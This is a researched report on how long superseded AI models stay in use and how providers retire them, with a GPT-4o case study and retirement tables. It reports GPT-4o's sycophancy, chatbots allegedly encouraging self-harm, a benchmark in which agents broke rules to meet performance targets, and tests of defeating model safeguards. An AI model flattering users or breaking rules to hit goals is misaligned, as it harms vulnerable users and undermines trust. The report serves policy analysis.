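# How long older, less safe AI models stay in use, and how they can be retired

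## Why replaced AI models stay in use

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a developer sets through training and a computer uses to turn a request into an answer. Developers release new models every few months, and most older ones keep running. In early December 2026, Anthropic's customers could still choose among six versions of its Claude Opus model, the oldest dated November 2025, according to *Model deprecations*, the company's public list of end dates for its models.

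A model counts as superseded once its developer or a rival offers a replacement that does the same work at least as well. Providers use different terms, which describe their own plans for a model. Anthropic calls a model deprecated when it still works but has a retirement date and a recommended replacement, and retired when requests to it fail. OpenAI calls that last state "shutdown". A superseded model can be neither deprecated nor retired. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 has four successors in its own line, but Anthropic still lists it as fully active.

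Providers have a reason to retire old models, since the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in line with the number served, according to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). But a provider can retire only the models it runs itself, and its customers often have good reasons to keep using the old ones.

### How a model behaves and what it makes possible

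An old model is "less safe" if it is more likely than the available replacement to cause harm in the same use. This definition covers the model's behaviour, not how much its abilities could help someone who wants to do harm. An old chatbot might give careless advice about medicine doses but be useless to a person planning a cyberattack, while its replacement is careful about doses but very useful to the attacker.

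Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) distinguish capabilities from propensities in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. More of a capability always helps with a task, while a propensity is a systematic tendency, such as risk-taking or flattery, that can do damage if there is too much or too little of it. They found that measures of both together predicted models' performance better than either measure alone. Regulators make a similar distinction. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers says they must examine a model's propensities as well as its capabilities when looking for sources of risk.

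Behaviour seems to improve with each generation overall, but with important exceptions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 language models in control of a simulated hospital robot. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring a sounding emergency alarm, and another model judged whether its responses violated medical ethics. Newer models tended to commit fewer violations, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between release date and violation rate (−1 would mean that every newer model was safer than every older one). GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest OpenAI model tested, committed violations in 93.3% of cases, compared with a median of 23.7% for all models with private weights. The trend was steady for Claude and GPT models but inconsistent for Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen.

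The results for computer code are similar. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) studied seven families of models, and in every family the newest model scored higher than the oldest at writing code that both worked and was secure.

Newer models are not always safer than the ones they replace when they work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested nine older models and their successors in the same 40 scenarios, which gave each agent a performance target that was easiest to hit by breaking a rule. The rate of misconduct fell in five pairs and rose in four. Only two of those changes were clearly larger than sampling noise, and both were increases. The rate rose from 6.3% in GPT-5.1 to 21.2% in GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% to 62.8% between two versions of xAI's Grok. In three other model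 families, the newer model's violations were less severe.

A study of real conversations gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) graded 14,420 health conversations from four countries and compared them by the model that had answered. In India the share of high-risk conversations rose from 10.9% with GPT-3.5 to 28.9% with GPT-5.1, and it also rose in Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. The order of the models stayed the same after adjustment for topic and country. But newer models also served later conversations, and the researchers could not fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of when the conversation took place. A model's age is therefore a fair first guess at how it behaves, but only a test in the same use can show whether that guess is right.

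Marginal risk is a useful measure for judging a model's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for how much a model's release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. By this measure, an old model's abilities are seldom a strong reason to retire it, because its replacement can do the same things at least as well. An important exception is when the old model is free to download but its replacement runs only on the developer's monitored servers. A wrongdoer may then prefer the old model, because he can remove its safeguards and use it without being monitored.

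### Who can switch a model off

Users hold models in four ways, and the power to end a model's use sits in a different place in each.

| How the user holds the model | Who runs it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Through the provider's app | The provider | The provider, for every user at once |
| Through the provider's API | The provider, or a partner cloud company | Each of them, on its own servers |
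| As open weights on a rented service | A hosting company | That company, for its own customers only |
| Self-hosted, or built into a device | The user | Whoever controls the machine |

In an app such as ChatGPT, the provider decides which models appear in the menu. Users don't have their own copies of the models and have no say in that decision. A provider can also keep a model in its app after formally retiring it, as Anthropic did when it kept Claude Opus 3 available to all paying users.

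An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The customer writes the model's name into the code, and those requests start to fail on the model's retirement date. When OpenAI retires a model, it also ends any versions that customers have fine-tuned, or trained further on their own data. Some access can continue after retirement. OpenAI offers some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and partner clouds set their own retirement dates. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 on its own platforms on 15 June 2026, but Amazon's cloud company, AWS, served it until 14 October, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. AWS also lets customers with a private arrangement keep a model longer.

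Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but many customers rent the model from a hosting company instead. This looks like using an ordinary API, but if the host drops the model, other hosts can still offer it. When AWS stopped serving Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on 7 July 2026, the decision bound only AWS and its customers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) covers 29 providers on a Chinese measurement platform, 23 of which offered the DeepSeek-V3 and R1 models. A customer turned away by one of those 23 could try the other 22 or run the weights themselves.

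When people host a model themselves, no one else can withdraw it. Download sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual wrongdoers, but it doesn't remove the copies people already have. No one makes the owners of those copies keep them up to date, either. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) counted, over a year, the internet-exposed servers running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own machine. From October 2025 onward, a version of the program from 2024 ranked second or third among all versions in use. This measures the age of the software, not the models, but it suggests that many owners set up a server and then leave it alone.

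Anyone who can switch a model off can usually also fix it. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company hosting a closed model can push a fix to every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish an update and hope that users adopt it. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model on shortened notice if it has security or compliance problems. A provider that keeps a retired model's weights can also bring it back, at least in principle, and Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists.

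### When switching pays

Most old models lose their users long before anyone switches them off, as people move to something better. Whether a given user moves depends on a simple comparison. Let *g* be what the user gains each month from the replacement, through lower prices, better answers or fewer mistakes. Let *T* be the number of months for which the user would otherwise have kept the old model, and *C* the one-time cost of switching. Switching pays when

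*g* × *T* > *C*.

Suppose a firm runs its customer service on an old model and expects to rebuild the whole system in 18 months. Switching to a newer model would save it 300 dollars a month, or 5,400 dollars before the rebuild. But testing the new model, rewriting instructions and retraining staff would cost 8,000 dollars. The firm would lose 2,600 dollars by switching, so it keeps the old model, which makes financial sense for the firm.

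Now suppose that the old model also does 200 dollars' worth of harm each month to people outside the firm, perhaps by leaking some of customers' data, and that the new one would not. Society would then gain 500 dollars a month from the switch, or 9,000 dollars over the 18 months. That exceeds the 8,000-dollar cost, so the firm should switch, but it still has no reason of its own to do so. A payment of a little over 2,600 dollars, or a rule that made the firm pay for the harm, would give it one.

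The example also shows that it is sometimes sensible to keep using a superseded model. If the outside harm came to less than about 144 dollars a month, switching would cost everyone together more than it was worth, and the old model should stay.

The work needed to switch models varies widely with how deeply the user has built the old model into other software. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) collected thousands of code changes from GitHub in which developers moved away from models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired. Applications that only sent text instructions to a model needed a median of 6 added lines, those in which the model used tools or acted as an agent needed 63, and those that looked things up in a document store needed 155. Applications built on a fine-tuned model needed nearly 700, because the earlier fine-tuning does not carry over to a new base model.

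Switching models also requires testing, most of which a count of lines leaves out. A reworded instruction that suits one model may fail with the next, so it has to be tested again. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first switch at the software firm Tursio took a couple of months. A set of prepared tests and a fixed procedure later cut that to a couple of weeks. For a commercial product line described in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), Casey, Roberts and colleagues had to check about once every 12 months that a new model maintained output quality, ran fast enough in every region and did not cost much more.

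That rhythm affects *T*. A firm that expects a still better model next spring may skip this one and pay for one move instead of two, so quick progress can keep people on old models for longer. A fixed shutdown date has the opposite effect. Once the firm knows it must pay the 8,000 dollars by a certain month, waiting only postpones the bill and loses the firm 300 dollars a month.

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of economic research on lock-in, describes how switching costs bind customers to a supplier and hinder them from moving to a more efficient one. With AI models, customers become attached to a version as well as to a company. Of the developers in Kim's sample who named a new model, only 8% had gone to a different provider.

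The inequality assumes that users do this calculation, and many evidently do not. Kim estimates that 82% of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date. For other users, *g* is negative because they like the old model better, so making the switch easier will not move them. Anthropic acknowledges that some people find a particular model especially useful or compelling even when newer ones are more capable. Many people felt this way about GPT-4o, which OpenAI kept available alongside its replacement.

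### How quickly users leave

If users differ in their gains and costs, they will leave at different times. A survival curve records the result: it gives the share of an original group that still uses the old model after *t* months. The simplest version has a constant half-life, *h*, the time in which half of the remaining users leave:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

With a half-life of 3 months, half the users remain after 3 months, a quarter after 6 and an eighth after 9. Each remaining user has about a 21% chance of leaving in a given month. With a half-life of 36 months, the chance is about 2%.

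Total use over time matters more than the number of users at any one moment, because harm builds up with use. A user-month is one person using a model for one month. If the number of users halves every *h* months, each original user contributes an average of *h*/ln 2 user-months in total, or about 1.44*h*.

Real groups include users who leave at different rates, which changes the overall decline in use a good deal. In a second invented example, an old model has 1,000 users, of whom 900 have a half-life of 3 months and 100 have a half-life of 36 months. The fast users might be people trying things out in an app, and the slow ones might be companies that have built the model into their products.

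| Month | Fast users remaining | Slow users remaining | Slow users as a share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 3 | 450 | 94 | 17% |
| 6 | 225 | 89 | 28% |
| 12 | 56 | 79 | 59% |
| 24 | 4 | 63 | 95% |
| 36 | fewer than 1 | 50 | over 99% |

Over the model's whole life, the 900 fast users account for about 3,900 user-months and the 100 slow users for about 5,200, or about 57% of all use. A shutdown at month 12 would inconvenience fewer than 140 people but remove about 48% of all user-months. A shutdown at month 24 would still remove 36%.

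The early figures are misleading. Half of the 1,000 users have left after about three and a half months. An analyst who took that as the half-life of the whole group would expect a shutdown at month 12 to remove only about 9% of total use, and might reasonably conclude that it was not worth doing.

Some evidence suggests that real users divide in this way. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, found "foundational cohorts" of early users who stayed with a model despite later releases. Li and colleagues saw older Qwen and DeepSeek versions still in use after newer ones had appeared, and suggest that a version becomes a stable baseline once it has passed a customer's own tests. They add that a snapshot of this kind cannot establish inertia, which would require following the same users over time. Car researchers can follow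 whole fleets over time through scrappage records, but such data are scarce for AI models. User-months are also a crude measure, because they give a hobbyist the same weight as a company that sends a million requests a day.

How much use a shutdown removes also depends on who holds the model. In the invented example, the shutdown at month 12 removes 48% of use only if it reaches everybody. If the 100 slow users all run downloaded copies on their own machines, the provider's shutdown reaches only the few remaining fast users and removes less than 3%.

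## GPT-4o: an older model kept available beside its replacement

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for six months after its replacement was released. OpenAI could withdraw the model from every ChatGPT user at once, but it needed two attempts to retire it.

### From release to retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and came to see it as an engine of growth, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*. GPT-4o's training helps explain its appeal. OpenAI showed users pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on millions of their choices. People often like answers that agree with them, so this kind of training can produce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

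In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o so sycophantic that people began baiting it with absurd questions. One user asked whether he was among the smartest and most moral people ever to live, and ChatGPT replied that he might be closer to that than he realised. OpenAI withdrew the update, but the version it restored was still sycophantic. An internal team had warned about the update before its release, but managers overruled the team because they prioritised engagement metrics.

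On Thursday 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost immediately, and that by Sunday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said GPT-4o would come back. He said it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on in their work. Only paying subscribers regained access. In October, Altman promised to keep GPT-4o available to paying adults, while acknowledging that it was harming some users.

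OpenAI's second attempt to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, after 21 months in the app, but would remain in the API for the time being. Users had 15 days' notice. The original Instant and Thinking versions of GPT-5, the model OpenAI had launched to replace GPT-4o, also left the menu on 13 February.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the timing: GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had more of the warmth and creative help that GPT-4o's users valued, and very few people still chose the old model. The *Wall Street Journal* reported a further reason that the announcement left out. OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer alternatives.

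### How many people still used it

OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it did not say how many people that was. Press estimates of about 800,000 assume 800 million users, while the 700 million weekly users that Platformer reported in August 2025 would give 700,000. Both totals count weekly ChatGPT users, but the 0.1% is a daily figure. If only half of the 700 million weekly users opened ChatGPT on a given day, GPT-4o had about 350,000 daily users. The Decoder's estimate of "hundreds of thousands" is about as precise as the published figure allows.

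The total number of people who used GPT-4o may have been much larger than the daily count. If each person had used it only one day a week, 700,000 daily users would have meant 4.9 million weekly users.

The low percentage is also weak evidence that people had lost interest. OpenAI moved everyone to GPT-5 in August, and afterwards only subscribers could go back to GPT-4o. If, for illustration, 5% of ChatGPT's users paid, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. On the survival curve above, the change of default removed most of the fast-leaving users in a single day, so those who remained in January were mainly the slow-leaving ones. Like a count of user-months, the percentage doesn't measure how heavily each person used the model.

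### The case for keeping it

Many of these users were worse off after switching. Subscribers told OpenAI that they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. In August, Platformer also found that some people had lost a working routine, while others felt bereft. One Reddit user wrote in a popular post that the model had helped them through anxiety and depression.

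Users campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions, including one that called for Altman to be retired instead of the model. A Syracuse University researcher who analysed the campaign's posts found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of them, so unhealthy dependence on a chatbot does not explain the whole campaign.

Some users said that the model had protected them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, feared that the shutdown itself could lead to suicides. One difficulty in retiring such a model is that the people most attached to it, who will find its removal hardest, may also be the ones it can harm most.

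Individual accounts cannot show how these effects balance, and much of the evidence of harm also consists of such accounts. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, has collected roughly 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model for more than a year, so it would probably account for many of the cases even if it were no more dangerous per conversation than its rivals.

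Users also objected to how little notice OpenAI gave. It gave none in August 2025 and about two weeks in 2026, after Altman had promised continued access. Platformer's column proposed that developers give people at least several months to switch, except where a model poses a risk of catastrophic harm. In OpenAI's defence, subscribers could already tell from the first removal that the company wanted to retire the model, and they had six months to try the alternatives.

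### Whether the replacement was safer

Retiring GPT-4o would reduce harm only if the models that took over its conversations behaved better in them. The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). Psychiatrists and psychologists judged whether each of more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations was desirable, comparing GPT-4o with a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had released on 3 October. OpenAI also estimated how many ChatGPT users have such conversations.

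| Subject of the conversation | Share of weekly users showing signs of it | Sample size (*n*) | Reduction in undesired responses, GPT-5 against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 0.07% | 677 | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 0.15% | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.15% | 507 | 42% |

These are large improvements, and clinicians judged the answers, which is better than having another model grade them. But OpenAI was testing its own product against its own definition of a good answer, and pairs of experts agreed on only 71–77% of judgements. OpenAI had also picked conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, so the results do not represent ordinary use. It published relative reductions without the underlying rates. A 39% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%, which would matter much less to users.

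The version of GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in August was updated in October, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the two versions. On a test of conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of responses that complied with OpenAI's policies rose from 27.3% for the 15 August version to 92.6% for the 3 October version. On a test of emotional reliance, it rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. OpenAI had built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which made a low score for the August version likely. It published no scores for GPT-4o on the same tests, so the addendum shows that GPT-5 improved after launch but not whether it was safer than GPT-4o when OpenAI first made the switch.

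A test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, suggests that GPT-5 may have been less safe than GPT-4o. For its report *The Illusion of AI Safety*, the Center sent each model 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that GPT-5 produced harmful content in 63 responses (53%) and GPT-4o in 52 (43%). GPT-5 also encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 99% of its responses, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

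The first difference may be due to chance. If the two sets of responses are independent, two equally safe models would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time with samples of this size. Comparing the responses prompt by prompt might give a firmer answer. Chance cannot explain the second difference, but an invitation to keep talking is harmful only if the rest of the conversation is harmful.

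A change in design may explain both results. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to use "safe completion", giving as much help as safety limits allow where an older model might have refused. The Center considered this less effective at preventing unsafe responses than the earlier system of refusals, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). Unlike a refusal, which usually ends the discussion, a partial answer gives the model more chances to include something harmful and leads naturally to an offer of more help.

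According to Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*, OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect the October update or other new protections, such as parental controls, and that the Center had accessed GPT-5 through the API, whereas ChatGPT adds its own safeguards. These objections limit what the test shows about ChatGPT after October, but they do not rebut the finding about the August model itself. If the Center used the API for both models, its comparison still stands, although people using the app may have received safer answers from each.

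Both comparisons can be right, because GPT-5 may have been no safer than GPT-4o on these subjects in August but considerably safer by late October. If so, bringing GPT-4o back did little harm at first compared with leaving everyone on GPT-5, and the safety case for retiring GPT-4o became strong only after the update. Even then, GPT-5 had serious faults. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* describes a test in which psychologists played people in a mental health crisis, and GPT-5 did not at first challenge a character who spoke of harming himself and his wife. The results include no comparison with GPT-4o.

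If GPT-4o had 700,000 users in January 2026, shortly before its shutdown, and they resembled ChatGPT's users in general, about 1,000 of them would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, based on OpenAI's figures. The true number could have been higher, since people in distress may have been especially drawn to a warm and agreeable model. However, by October 2025 OpenAI had begun to redirect sensitive conversations to safer models, so some people who had selected GPT-4o would have received answers from a newer model when they were most at risk. This kind of redirection removes an old model from its most dangerous use while keeping it available for other uses, and it probably reduced the additional safety benefit of shutting GPT-4o down.

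Comparisons beyond OpenAI also show large but uneven progress. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measured how long experts needed to defeat the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. For requests related to biological misuse, the time rose about 40-fold, from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The Institute did not name the systems, so part of the increase may reflect differences between companies rather than between generations of models. Safeguards improved much less against other kinds of misuse and at some developers, and more capable models were not reliably better protected. The effort a company had put into its defences seemed to matter most. An audit by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found that products still differed. About 35% of its 420 attempts to obtain harmful content succeeded in full, but some systems nearly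 always refused while others did much worse.

### What the lawsuits allege

Since the summer of 2025, plaintiffs in the United States have sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued first. Seven more suits followed in November on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative.

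In their petition to have the cases handled together, filed with the court order in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers allege that OpenAI caused the harm by designing ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency through sycophancy, human-like mannerisms, constant availability and a memory that stored intimate personal details. Memory and constant availability are features of the app rather than of GPT-4o, so withdrawing the model leaves them in place.

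The judge granted the petition to coordinate the cases on 3 February 2026, ten days before GPT-4o left ChatGPT. The order covers 12 cases. Some press reports gave 13, perhaps because the plaintiffs' updated list included a case the judge declined to add. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raine family and one other plaintiff opposed it. *Case Update*, by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the plaintiffs, says the cases share an allegation that GPT-4o is a defective product. In the procedural order, the judge found that the cases were complex and suitable for joint handling, but made no finding about the model.

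In early 2026, the court in the Raine case had not yet decided whether OpenAI owed a legal duty, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it had caused the death, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

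New legal claims continued after GPT-4o's retirement, because withdrawing a model does not undo harm it may already have caused. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026), published in July, reports a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. State governments have also sued, beginning with Florida in June. Eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and they also cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that the company was manipulating users to increase engagement.

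By 1 December 2026, the coordinated group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute was still whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that design choices favouring emotional intimacy over safety are product defects.

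One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and failed to end the conversation after he began to express suicidal thoughts in late March. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from the app more than a month before. If the allegations are correct, a newer model was involved, and retiring GPT-4o did not end the danger that the earlier plaintiffs attribute to it.

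## Retirement schedules for models sold through an API

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but nothing changed for companies that used it through the API. API customers build products around a particular model, so providers publish an end date for it, usually months ahead.

### From notice to failed requests

A provider begins retiring a commercial model by emailing the customers who use it and publishing an end date and a recommended replacement. The model works as before until that date, and then requests to it fail. On Anthropic's API, failed requests return a 404 error, the same code a web browser gets for a missing page.

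Before a model is retired, the customer has to find every program that uses it. Anthropic lets customers download a record of their usage, broken down by model and access key, which helps a firm find programs it has forgotten. Anthropic emails retirement notices only to customers of its own API. Customers who use Claude through a cloud platform have to look up the dates that apply to them.

Providers sometimes close a model to new users before retiring it. In June 2024, OpenAI limited GPT-4-32k, a version of GPT-4 for long documents, to existing users, almost a year before shutting it down. Google blocks new access to a model on its cloud platform one month before retiring it. This stops the number of users from growing without forcing existing users to switch models.

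Some customers notice a retirement only when something breaks, which is likely when the retired model is a backup. *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working*, a developer's post on Google's developer forum, describes a system for reading scanned documents whose main model failed in June 2026. The software then switched to its backup, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which Google had shut down 17 days earlier.

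### How much notice customers get

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. Specialised variants and image generators get three months, and preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance concerns require it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for every publicly released model.

Anthropic used to give much more notice than its minimum. Customers had six months before it retired Claude 2 in July 2025, and slightly longer for Claude Opus 3. Since December 2025, every notice period has been between 60 and 62 days. OpenAI's notice periods have also varied. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that the company gave three days' notice in March 2023 before ending its Codex programming models, although it lists one of them again among the models shut down in January 2024. In August 2026, OpenAI's policy did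 not list image generators among the exceptions to its six-month rule. By mid-November, the company had added them and had given GPT-Image-2 customers three months' notice.

GPT-4o also got three months' notice, although it is a generally available model. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini from the API on 14 January 2027. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) noted that this was half the promised notice and that the last weeks fell over Christmas and New Year. The date had not changed by 4 December, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

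OpenAI has not explained the short notice in its list of retirements or its *Changelog*. Safety is an unlikely reason, although OpenAI's safety exception would allow short notice and its officials had worried about GPT-4o's effects on ChatGPT users. The same notice covers GPT-4.1, which was not the focus of those worries. The two versions of GPT-4o that remain in the API date from August and November 2024, before the April 2025 update that made the model notoriously sycophantic. OpenAI had already withdrawn the API version that tracked ChatGPT's GPT-4o, on 17 February 2026. And it gave the full six months' notice when it announced the end of the original May 2024 version.

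It seems more likely that OpenAI wanted to run fewer models. In April 2026 it emailed developers about an earlier round of shutdowns, saying it wanted to improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler, according to *Deprecation notice*, a thread on its developer forum. OpenAI may have had the same reasons for the October notice, but it has not confirmed this.

### How long models last

The table gives the service lives of some of the main OpenAI and Anthropic models, based on the companies' retirement lists. Each service life runs from the date in the model's name to its end date on the company's own API. The names of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo omit the year, which is 2023 for GPT-4 and 2024 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The date in a name can be a few weeks before the public release, so some of the figures are slightly too high.

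| Model | Low-cost model? | Date in name | End date in the API | Service life in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 25 January 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 33 |
| GPT-4o, first version | No | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 18 July 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 30 |
| GPT-4o, second version | No | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 |
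| GPT-4.1 | No | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Yes | 14 April 2025 | 23 October 2026 | 18 |
| o3 | No | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 16 April 2025 | 23 October 2026 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | No | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5 mini and nano | Yes | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
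| Claude 3 Opus | No | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | No | 29 February 2024 | 21 July 2025 | 17 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Yes | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | No | 22 October 2024 | 28 October 2025 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | 22 October 2024 | 19 February 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | No | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
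| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 1 October 2025 | None announced | More than 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 1 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 15 |

The October shutdowns went ahead, as *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported a few days later. The dates after 5 December 2026 are plans.

OpenAI's models have been retired sooner and sooner, from 40 months for GPT-4 to 16 for GPT-5. Anthropic's models show no similar trend, and most of those dated since mid-2024 have lasted between 12 and 16 months. Nearly all the main models that the two companies dated before December 2025 now have an end date, so the absence of recent models that will last longer exaggerates OpenAI's trend only slightly, if at all.

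Newer models are sometimes scheduled for retirement before older ones. GPT-5 is due to be removed from the API 34 days before the last versions of GPT-4o. A customer who switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 at its release would therefore have to switch again sooner than a customer who stayed on one of those versions.

Anthropic's cheaper models have outlasted its flagships, as might be expected, since they cost less to run and often do routine work that nobody wants to disturb. Claude 3 Haiku lasted about three months longer than Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3.5 Haiku lasted almost four months longer than the Sonnet model released on the same date. Haiku 4.5 was still fully active in early December 2026, after Sonnet 4.5 had been retired. Because Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, Haiku 4.5 will be available for at least 16 months in total.

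OpenAI's cheap models have no such advantage. OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o mini on the same day as the last versions of GPT-4o, and all three sizes of GPT-5 together. It retired GPT-4.1 nano, the cheapest GPT-4.1 model, nearly three months before the rest of that family, and o4-mini seven weeks before o3.

How long a model stays available probably depends more on when its successor arrives than on its price. From early 2024 to October 2025, Anthropic released six versions of Sonnet but only three of its smaller model, Haiku, so each Haiku went longer without a successor. OpenAI has tended to release small and large models together and to retire them in batches.

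### Automatic upgrades

A provider can also redirect requests to a newer model instead of letting them fail. Google began doing this with several Gemini models in the autumn of 2026. On 8 October it sent all requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older model had been generally available for only eight weeks, and Google had given no earlier warning of its retirement in its release notes.

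Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash were available for longer, about 17 months, but Google also retired them quickly. On 18 September it limited both models to existing users and said it would keep serving them until further notice. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, the company deprecated both models on 2 November and redirected their traffic on 1 December.

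Before this, Google had tended to keep models longer than it had to. In late 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* gave February 2026 as the earliest date for shutting down Gemini 2.0 Flash, which ran until 1 June. Google's cloud platform has a separate calendar, and the company announces a model's retirement date there only after releasing the next stable version. All four versions of Gemini 1.5 lasted exactly one year on that platform.

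Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, upgrades some customers automatically before it retires a model. Its standard deployments of GPT-4o were due to end on 31 March 2026. Automatic upgrades began on 9 March, according to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*. Other deployments, such as those with reserved capacity, had until 1 October.

Redirection moves users who are slow to switch, including owners of forgotten programs, without requiring them to do anything. But it gives them a model they have not tested. Google warned of several incompatible changes between Gemini 2.5 and its replacements, so some redirected requests may still fail. Google also bills redirected customers at the new model's rates. Former users of Gemini 2.5 Pro now pay for Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose price is about to double, according to Digital Matters.

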